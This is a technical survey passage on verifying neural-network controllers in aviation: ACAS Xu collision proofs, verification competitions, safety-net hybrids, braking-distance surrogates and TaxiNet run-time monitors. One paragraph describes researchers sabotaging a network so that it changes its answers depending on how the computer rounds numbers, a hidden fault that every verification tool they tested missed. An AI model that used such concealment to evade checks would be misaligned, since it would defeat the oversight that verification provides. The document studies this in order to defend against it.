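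Both drones were slow and both intruders fast, so Bak and Tran tried setting a minimum speed for the drone. They limited its speed to 1,000–1,200 ft/s, used a finer grid, and proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

The limit could not go much lower, because the rounded system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. Further refinement produced a collision under the original networks in which the drone was flying at 964.1 ft/s. In this encounter, the aircraft start at different altitudes and lose their vertical separation after 75 seconds, when they are 498.5 ft apart. This is only 1.5 ft inside the threshold for a near mid-air collision.

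Limiting the intruder's speed did not remove the problem. A drone at 111 ft/s collided with an intruder at 390 ft/s after the network's advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch came as the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where its bearing value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the network's error.

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
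|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Original networks have collisions |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Rounded system proved safe |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Original networks have a collision at 964.1 |
| 111 | 390 | Original networks have a collision |
| 200 | 185 | Rounded system proved safe |

The last row repeats the conditions of an earlier study of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS. That study needed 227 processor-hours to prove safety at one fixed speed for each aircraft. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute at the same two speeds, on larger networks.

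Simulation rarely found unsafe paths at the dangerous speeds. Earlier researchers had tested the original compressed system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, keeping their own favourable assumptions and choosing the starting states at random. They ran a hundred batches at equal altitude and a hundred with shrinking vertical separation. The equal-altitude batches averaged 17.07 unsafe paths each. The batches with shrinking separation averaged 0.07, or about seven unsafe paths in 150 million runs.

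In the equal-altitude collisions, the drone averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. (The paper's text swaps the two aircraft.) The fastest drone to collide in the simulations flew at 452 ft/s, but the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. With changing separation, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 ft/s. A developer who relied on the simulations might have set a minimum speed of 500 ft/s and wrongly believed that it ruled out these collisions.

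### From the proof to an operating limit

A minimum speed of 1,000 ft/s (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than airliners cruise, at roughly 800 ft/s, and close to the speed of sound at sea level, about 1,120 ft/s. Most drones could never reach it, and one that could would not have the system's protection while taking off, landing or circling over a target. The limit makes the networks safe in the model because no intruder is then much faster than the drone. It is almost useless as an operating rule, so the practical response to the failed proof is to redesign the networks.

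Even within the safe range, the proof covers only the rounded system, not the original. For every encounter in a grid cell, the rounded system gives the advice computed at the cell's representative point, which the proof checked. The original networks receive the exact values and may advise something else near the edge of the cell. A finer grid makes such differences smaller but doesn't rule them out. Bak and Tran state that the original can be unsafe even if the rounded system is safe. They replayed each of their counterexamples on the original system, so those do apply to it.

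A developer could close this gap by installing the rounding step on the drone, so that the aircraft runs the same system the proof covers. The rounded system would behave like a large table but need little more memory than the networks. Bak and Tran expect that rounding would usually reduce performance slightly. The proof would still assume perfect sensors, instant obedience to the system's commands and an intruder that flies straight. Another design keeps part of the original table and uses the networks only where a proof supports them.

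### Rounding inside the computer

Most network proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more digit than the format can hold. The answer is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the operations are reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. The output of a network can therefore depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once.

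Rounding errors can make the verification tool give a wrong answer. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

A correct proof about real numbers may also not hold for the network running on the aircraft. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrated the problem by sabotaging a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a unit that computes a sum like the ones above and changes the network's answers when the result shows that the computer is using a particular kind of arithmetic. On one graphics processor, a sabotaged network classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it processed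 ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time. Every verification tool they tested missed the sabotage in at least two of the networks.

Nothing suggests that the ACAS Xu prototype contains such a unit. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and would matter mainly where two advisories have almost equal scores. Szász and colleagues note that a proof can cover the deployed network if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order and the verification tool follows that order with the same precision. Bak and Tran avoid part of the problem because their method runs the networks instead of reasoning about their layers. Their result would still apply to a drone only if the drone's computer produced the same advisories at the same grid points, which a developer could test directly.

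The annual competition for network verification tools had to change its rules for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the input must now meet the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output is off by up to 0.0001 is still accepted, but it no longer overturns another tool's proof. Results in borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer rounds numbers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, including the overall winner, which gave one.

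### What the tools can verify in 2026

Reluplex took minutes to days to answer open-loop questions about the ACAS Xu prototype, and it could not answer some of them. Such questions are now routine for verification tools. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 and refuting 47. The 186 include a property on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017.

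One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Bak and a colleague built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it in the main track. Eleven teams competed in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The results that Ladner and colleagues report for other networks show how far the tools now reach:

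| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| Quadrotor controller with stability certificate | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Generator of road images with a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
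| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of inputs seems to affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of parameters. A tool can cut the range of five inputs into small boxes and check each separately, but thousands of inputs produce far too many boxes. The percentages are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the organisers of the two image-classifier tests left out pictures that a simple method could verify.

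The questions about image classifiers are also much narrower than those about ACAS Xu. They concern whether a small change to the pixels of one picture can change its label. Such a proof doesn't show whether the network would recognise an aircraft in a new picture, which a camera-guided drone would need to do. Cofer similarly lists ACAS Xu among the functions with a simple operational domain, for which developers may be able to show that a network has no unintended behaviour, and describes perception as the hardest kind of function to verify.

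Closed-loop proofs remain smaller. The competition includes some as questions about a single network that combines the controller, the equations of motion and a certificate. The certificate is a function that marks out a set of safe states. A tool must show that no step leads out of this set, as with the loop invariant of a braking car. Three tools settled all 12 questions of this type, which covered control tasks with two to six state variables.

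The quadrotor questions concern stability, meaning that the controller brings the aircraft back towards a steady state. Two tools settled all 80, and no other tool settled more than 11 per cent. The model describes a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, and it uses a small network trained to approximate the real equations of motion. A proof about this model therefore does not cover errors in that approximation. The competition's ten standard ACAS Xu properties are still the open-loop ones from 2017, so settling all of them would not answer Bak and Tran's question about collisions.

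## Neural networks allowed only where a proof holds

Bak and Tran's safe speed range was almost useless because it restricted the whole drone. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, restrict the neural networks instead. They divide the range of possible encounters into small boxes and let a network give advice only in boxes where a proof shows that it agrees with the standard ACAS Xu table. In the other boxes, the drone uses entries from the table, which takes some memory but does not reduce the drone's speed range.

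High average agreement with the table would not be enough. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the original 45 networks with the tables they imitate. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where they order a turn.

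### Permission box by box

The hybrid design has three parts: the networks, a "safety net" of stored table entries, and a check module that looks up the current box and selects which of the two to use. This is a form of run-time assurance, except that engineers work out before the flight where the drone must switch to the table.

The corners of each box are neighbouring grid points of the table. A network may act in a box if

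decisions_network(box) ⊆ decisions_table(box)

The left side is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set the table gives at the box's corners. In about 87 per cent of boxes all the corners agree, so the network must give that advisory throughout. If the table gives a weak left turn at some corners and a strong left turn at the others, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, but never "clear of conflict".

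The condition does not guarantee exactly the same output as the table, although Damour and colleagues describe the result that way. If one corner has a strong left turn and another a strong right, the network passes even if it picks the opposite turn from the table at some points. The network fails if it gives an advisory that no corner has, even where interpolating the table would give the same advisory.

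### A fast check, then an exact one

To clear a box, a tool must show that no advisory outside the table's set can win anywhere in it. Damour and colleagues first run DeepPoly, a fast tool that encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines. If the input x of a ReLU ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the output is at most

u(x − l)/(u − l)

and at least 0 or x, whichever line the tool chooses.

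The small network from the previous section adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. It shows why bounding units with lines works better than bounding them with ranges. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2. DeepPoly bounds the first unit above by the line (x + 1)/2 and the second by (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these are added, so DeepPoly proves that the sum cannot exceed 1 without splitting either unit into its two cases.

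DeepPoly's linear bounds are usually looser than the true output range, and the error accumulates through the layers of a deep network. DeepPoly can therefore return only "proved" or "unknown". It quickly verifies input boxes where one advisory scores much better than the others, but often fails where the scores are close. Damour and colleagues pass the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. Most of the boxes that are hard to verify are in regions where the system orders a turn.

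The check used a drone speed of 438 ft/s, an intruder speed of 414 ft/s and no vertical separation left. Only the distance, the bearing and the intruder's heading varied, which gave 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks. The exact solvers took 63 hours for the original networks, and 48 and 56 hours for two new sets.

### Training for a larger permitted region

One of the two new sets keeps the shape of the original networks, with six layers of 50 units, and the other has four layers that narrow from 128 units to 16. Damour and colleagues trained both sets on every entry in the table and encouraged overfitting. Engineers normally try to avoid overfitting because it is harmful when a network must handle cases it has not seen, but the aim here is to copy a known table.

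At fixed speeds, the drone can store a failed box as two opposite corners of three numbers each, which takes 24 bytes. The original networks' failed boxes take up 974 kB, so there are about 40,600 of them, 13 per cent of the total. For the new networks, the paper gives about 4 kB, which would be about 170 boxes.

The 4 kB figure is doubtful. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, attribute 162 kB and 39 kB to the same two sets of networks. Even the larger of these would mean that only about 2 per cent of boxes failed, so the improvement is large in either case. But later networks did not come close to it, according to ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse that continued the work:

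| Networks | Boxes passed, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes passed, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 5 days | not finished | over a year |
| Trained on misleading inputs | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Trained with a Lipschitz bound | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The training method affects both the result of a proof and how long it takes. A Lipschitz bound stops the scores from changing sharply inside a box, which makes the straight-line estimates tighter. The network with this bound passed slightly fewer boxes than the other network, but its check was about ten times faster when the speeds varied. A developer who expects to retrain often might prefer the bounded network for its faster check.

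Letting both speeds vary multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. Even the best networks in the table then fail in 2.4 million of them. Each five-dimensional box needs 40 bytes, so the list of failed boxes would take about 97 MB. This is far less than the full tables need, but much more than 4 kB.

### The table as the requirement

Damour and colleagues set out a safety case of about 120 elements. Its central step relies on the ACAS Xu tables being part of a standard that the authorities have already accepted. A controller that gives the same advice as the tables therefore meets the functional requirement, and the developers do not have to show separately that the advice is good. The box check finds every situation in which a network might depart from the tables, and the safety net handles those situations.

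They contrast this with the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex, which have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard. A network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the table in many encounters. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues later applied the same kind of argument to a draft of the aviation standard for machine learning in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), but they stressed that the reading of the draft was their own.

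The argument's weakness is that a faithful copy repeats any fault in the original. For example, a network trained on the early airliner table could have passed the box check and still reproduced the faults that Jeannin and colleagues found in that table.

Boniol and colleagues directly tested the five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input's binary digits, with identical branches merged. Each diagram gives the same advisory as its table at every grid point, and a computer can search it for violations of a property. Four of the ten Reluplex properties failed in at least one table.

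These failures do not prove that the tables are unsafe. Two of the four properties hold when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and fail only after certain turns. Katz and colleagues had checked some properties on only one network. A property may also be wrong, as one of the Katz properties was. Boniol and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the system's ground truth should be the tables or higher-level statements of what the aircraft ought to do. The safety case of Damour and colleagues depends on the tables being the ground truth.

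Their safety case acknowledges that conformity with standardised data may not be sufficient, and records this as a "defeater", a reason for doubting a claim. They therefore also compare the hybrid with the real table in simulations, and they plan to add a closed-loop analysis. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a suitable method, which two of the group had already helped to develop.

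The fixed speeds are a more immediate limitation. Damour and colleagues say that their pair of speeds is usually the worst case, because the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft. But that similarity does not show that a network copies the table equally well at other speeds. The collisions in Bak and Tran's simulations typically involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, unlike the pair in the proof. The 2023 results cover all the speeds in the table, but still only encounters where the aircraft have already lost vertical separation.

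### Cheaper guarantees, and no network at all

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published the first open-source safety nets in 2026. They used two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran each network at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the software rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, as Bak and Tran's rounded system does. This is much easier than a box proof, but without interpolation the advice changes less smoothly.

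The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of points in the turning system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one, but the stored corrections for the vertical system still take up 221 of its 223 MiB. Because these corrections fix every error, even a poor network would meet the requirement, and better training only reduces the memory needed. The turning system also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 ft/s, and Christensen and colleagues warn that a full-scale version would be considerably larger.

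Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams may make the neural network unnecessary. They take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the table itself and an estimated 65 MB or more for networks with a safety net. On four small computer boards, they also ran much faster on average than the networks. Their main drawback is that they can handle only one intruder, because they keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores that ACAS Xu combines when it meets several intruders at once.

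### A braking distance that is never too short

Airbus researchers have used neural networks to estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. The reference model for this calculation needs too much memory and computing time to run on board, so a network serves as a fast substitute, or surrogate. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that the two kinds of error have different consequences. An estimate that is too long may rule out a usable runway, while one that is too short may send the aircraft off the end. The property to prove is therefore one-sided:

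network(x) ≥ reference(x) for every landing condition x.

The simplest approach is to add a safety margin to every estimate. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*, Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) run the trained network on a separate calibration set, find its largest underestimate, and raise all its outputs by that amount. They then bound the probability that a new estimate will still be too low.

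The bound must account for the margin being chosen from the same data. If the margin were fixed in advance, 181,000 independent samples without an underestimate would limit the probability of an underestimate to about 1 in 8,700, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the samples were misleading. The Airbus bound holds for all possible margins at once, so the engineers can choose one after seeing the data. With 181,000 calibration samples and the same confidence, it limits the probability to 1 in 2,500.

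A large airline can make 2,500 landings in a day, but an estimate that is a metre short does not necessarily cause an overrun. The error rate applies only to landings drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If the samples cover all conditions evenly but an airline mostly uses short, wet runways, its rate could be higher.

Before the shift, more than half of the estimates were too short. Afterwards, at most 1 in 100,000 were too short in tests, but the mean squared error rose from about 5 to between 94 and 142. The lowest error after the shift came from a network trained to account for it. Ducoffe gives no units, so the increase in metres of runway is unknown, but the typical error grew by a factor of four or five.

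### Proving the margin

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, replace the probability with a proof. They assume that the reference is monotonic, so that raising any input, such as landing speed, never shortens the distance. They make the network monotonic too, by allowing no negative weights and using only activation functions that never decrease. They then divide the inputs into cells and require the network's value at the lowest corner a of each cell to be at least the reference value at the highest corner b. For any x in the cell,

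network(x) ≥ network(a) ≥ reference(b) ≥ reference(x).

The engineers have to check only one inequality per cell, and the guarantee then covers every point inside it.

This guarantee makes the network overestimate stopping distances, and larger cells make the overestimate worse. Suppose the reference is v²/(2b) with braking at 3 m/s², and one cell covers landing speeds from 60 to 62 m/s. The true distance at 60 m/s is 600 m, but the network must give at least 641 m, the distance for 62 m/s. If the cell ends at 60.5 m/s, the network needs to give only 610 m. Smaller cells reduce the runway required, but with six inputs, halving every side multiplies the number of cells by 64.

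Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an unnamed aircraft function with six inputs, and Ducoffe later presented the results in the talk on braking distance. The typical error rose from 3.3 to 309 with a regular grid of cells, and to 446 when the engineers had only a fixed data set. An ordinary network trained on values raised by 300 had an error of 303 and stayed at or above the true value in all tests, but it was not guaranteed to do so in every case. On the regular grid, then, nearly all the lost accuracy came from the size of the margin rather than from the proof.

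In that application, the aircraft takes an action only if the output passes a threshold test. With the guaranteed network, the margin acts as an operating limit, so the aircraft takes the action less often, and only when doing so is safe according to the reference.

A proof after training can also justify a smaller margin. Ducoffe bounds the network's output in each cell with straight lines, as DeepPoly does, and compares the lowest possible output with the reference. This method does not require a monotonic network. In Ducoffe's example, the bounds showed that the network was highly conservative, so the margin could be reduced. In a separate check, an exact solver took under 10 hours on a laptop to test whether the estimate always moves in the right direction when certain inputs change.

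All these guarantees compare the network with the reference model, so they share the weakness of the hybrid ACAS Xu. If the reference overestimates the grip of a wet runway, a network that never gives a shorter distance than the reference can still give one that is too short.

### Still on the ground

There is no public record of either design flying. ANITI reports that one of the hybrid's networks took about 534,000 processor cycles to run on an embedded chip, or about half a millisecond at 1 GHz, which is fast enough for a system that decides once a second. The measurement covers only that network. The braking-distance networks were still a research example in 2025, used throughout *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial given at Airbus.

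A related Airbus project shows how much harder the problem becomes with more inputs. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes research prototypes that predict stress in an aircraft's structure from 216 load values, for planning maintenance. At about 45 per cent of the 1,000 points tested, the predictions did not stay within set bounds when the inputs changed by up to 5 per cent.

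## TaxiNet: what a camera-guided aircraft must perceive

TaxiNet takes a camera image as input, whereas the ACAS Xu networks take a few physical quantities, and engineers can say in advance which advisory is right for each combination of those. Boeing developed TaxiNet as an experimental system for steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway, as part of the Assured Autonomy programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues,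 2020) describes TaxiNet as a simple prototype, not a system for deployment.

### Why "correct perception" has no formula

The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline. A requirement for the network is much harder to write. A rule such as "if the aircraft is 3 m to the right, report about 3 m" would need a definition of every array of pixels that the camera could record from that position, in sun or rain, with worn paint or tyre marks. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) that this means defining all the images that look like a runway. Nobody has such a definition, so engineers train the network on labelled examples instead.

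Proofs about small pixel changes to a single image, like those for image classifiers, help little here because a wing's shadow changes many pixels by a large amount. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) describes the underlying problem as the lack of a mathematical link between the aircraft's state and the camera image, and derives one for landing from the geometry of a perspective camera. This geometry determines where the runway's edges appear in the image, but not how a shadow or a wet surface changes their appearance.

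### The weakest condition on the estimates

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models only the controller and the aircraft, leaving the camera and the network out of the proof. It allows the network's estimates to take any value and computes which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. These sequences define the weakest assumption about the network that guarantees the modelled aircraft's safety, so any network that violates it can cause a failure.

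The smallest model divides the taxiway into three sections. The centre section extends 2.7 m either side of the centreline, and the left and right sections cover the rest, out to the edges 8 m from the centreline. The model also classifies the aircraft's heading as left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees and a limit of 35 degrees, beyond which the aircraft would be difficult to manoeuvre. At each step the controller commands a left turn, a right turn or no turn.

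Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly places it in the left section. The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves into the right section, now pointing right. If it goes straight on, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns further right, it exceeds the heading limit. Only a left turn is safe. Working through every position in this way gives the following table:

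| Actual section | Actual heading | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | Any |
| Centre | Left | Straight, right |
| Centre | Right | Straight, left |
| Right | Straight | Straight, left |
| Right | Right | Left |
| Left | Straight | Straight, right |
| Left | Left | Right |

The controller's commands determine which estimates the network must avoid, so the requirement on perception can be stated without referring to pixels. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller turn left: "right section, pointing right", "right section, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". When the aircraft is in the right section and pointing right, the first estimate is correct, the other two are wrong but harmless because they also produce a left turn, and the remaining six are dangerous.

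An algorithm generates the assumption for finer grids too. With 101 sections and three headings, the assumption has 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute. Before generating any assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the model with perfect perception and found no errors, which rules out faults in the modelled controller.

### The assumption as a test and as a monitor

The table is a more useful standard for testers than accuracy. They can take an image with a known position and check whether the estimate falls in the permitted set. If the camera and network always met these local specifications, the modelled system would be safe, but tests on sample images can't show that they always do. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

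The network's estimates can lead to safe commands much more often than they are correct. How often it confuses one section or heading with another was measured on 11,108 images. The frequencies in the published model imply that when an aircraft is in the right-hand section and pointing right, the network gets both correct only about 31 per cent of the time. About 74 per cent of its estimates lead to the safe left turn, which leaves about a one-in-four chance of a dangerous command at that step.

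The second use is as a run-time monitor that checks the estimates and raises an alarm when one would lead to an unsafe command. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never violates either safety limit. It also showed that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly when the network is more accurate. If every alarm stops the aircraft, the system may be safe but of little use on a long taxi route.

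The monitor does not measure the aircraft's position. It calculates where the aircraft should be from the commands that the estimates have caused, which is possible because the model is deterministic and starts from a known place. The monitor's seven states match the seven rows of the table. This method misses two kinds of error. First, the monitor raises no alarm when a wrong estimate leads to a permitted command, so a false reading can move the aircraft from the centre to the edge without an alarm. Second, the calculated position can be wrong if the real aircraft moves differently from the model, for example because a wheel slips. The monitor may then place the aircraft in the centre and approve "straight" while the aircraft is rolling off the edge. Detecting this second error requires a monitor that compares the measured motion with the physical model.

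### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues kept the perception network in the proof but replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling its training data. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator. Its inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then joined the generator to the perception network to form a single network that has four inputs instead of 128 pixels and can be analysed with existing tools.

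The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a tool computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used them to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. The proof shows that an aircraft starting anywhere between the runway edges, 10 m either side of the centreline, stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is no more than 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The result is inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards, and many of these probably have no room to turn. The resulting operating limit restricts where and at what angle the pilot may engage the system.

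The proof needed a much simpler system than the original. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and trained a smaller network to imitate the first generator. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. The training pictures came from one 200 m stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They measured how closely the generator could match each training picture, but a shadow missing from those pictures does not affect this score.

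The newer generators in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replace the unexplained extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of light levels. The smallest taxiing model has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen runway frames slightly better than the earlier generator, which has 2.76 million.

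Akinwande and colleagues ran their full verification on a car's emergency braking, not on taxiing. With colour images, the method proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them yet. Most of the failures come from the car's braking limit rather than from perception, since no controller could stop the car in almost a third of the starting states, even at the benchmark's maximum braking rate. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generated images to a real camera.

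### Failures found in simulation

Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's network in X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by varying conditions such as cloud, rain, time of day and starting position. To succeed, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

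The researchers traced many of the failures to specific causes. The network did badly in the early morning and at places where a crossing runway hid the markings of the one in use. It also behaved erratically on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, but this stopped when they turned off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading, every run that had failed succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

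They then retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of runway start and crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed by several metres there, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training the second network in the table with more pictures of the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Fixing a known failure can evidently create new ones, so the whole search has to be repeated for each retrained network.

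The search provides no conclusive evidence about conditions it leaves out. Fremont and colleagues dropped tyre marks from their search after early experiments showed a negligible effect. A year later, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, found that a long stretch of black skid marks covering the centreline could make the aircraft leave the runway. A targeted search can find such cases only if someone thinks to include them. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, used an algorithm to look for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that causes a failure, but this method also tests only some of the possible sequences.

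The 86 per cent does not contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues. They verified a much smaller network on a short piece of runway, whereas Fremont and colleagues varied the weather, the time of day and the starting position over 2 km. Their simulations are more informative for deciding where TaxiNet could operate, because they identify conditions to exclude.

### A demonstration built to ASTM F3269

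If neither proof nor testing can establish that the network is safe, a developer can try to make the aircraft safe despite it. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents such a design for Boeing's taxiing platform. The design follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard for limiting the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. The standard's developers want the US aviation regulator to accept monitors and the architecture around them as sufficient, so that a company can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft.

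Four monitors watch the system:

- **GPS.** This monitor calculates the cross-track error from the satellite velocity signal and is the preferred source.
- **Computer vision.** Conventional edge and pattern detection finds the centreline. The system uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position.
- **Inertial.** This monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, when the other two are unavailable.
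- **Confidence.** This one checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, and helps decide when normal operation may resume.

A selector continually picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager predicts where the aircraft is heading and commands "normal", "slow" or "halt". Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

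The formal proofs cover the logic around the network but not the network's estimates. Engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the software meets them. A tool called AGREE checked that each component's guarantees match the assumptions of the components that depend on it. The proofs assume that the position monitors' error bounds are correct, so if the GPS error exceeds its stated bound, the verified logic will act on a wrong position.

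To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Cofer acknowledges that the approach is useful only if the monitors and the backup are easier to verify than the network. They are easier to verify for taxiing, because conventional instruments can measure the position that the network estimates, and the backup only has to stop the aircraft. There is no equally simple instrument for checking a network that recognises pedestrians.

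### When the backup can still help

A monitor that detects danger correctly can still act too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but it will. The handover from the main controller to the backup is safe in a state x only if

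φ(t; x) ∈ A for every t ≥ 0,

where φ(t; x) is the state after the backup has controlled the vehicle for t seconds, and A is the set of acceptable states. In words, the backup must still be able to keep the vehicle out of trouble from wherever it takes over. Software can't simulate forever, so in practice it predicts a limited time ahead and checks that the vehicle ends in a state it can remain in safely, such as standing still on the runway.

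For example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and points 10 degrees away from the centreline of a runway whose edges are 10 m from it. The backup takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s². The aircraft rolls another 8.75 m, which moves it 1.5 m sideways, so the backup must take over before the cross-track error reaches 8.5 m. If the monitor's position can be wrong by 1 m, the limit becomes 7.5 m. At 2.5 m/s the aircraft moves only 0.5 m sideways while stopping, so a "slow" command widens the limit within which the network may keep steering to 9.5 m, or 8.5 m with the position error.

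The time between checks also affects when a backup controller must take over. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the decision software checks the robot's state at least once every Δ seconds. It hands over control if the robot could leave the safe region in less than 2Δ seconds, because waiting for the next check might leave no time to do so.

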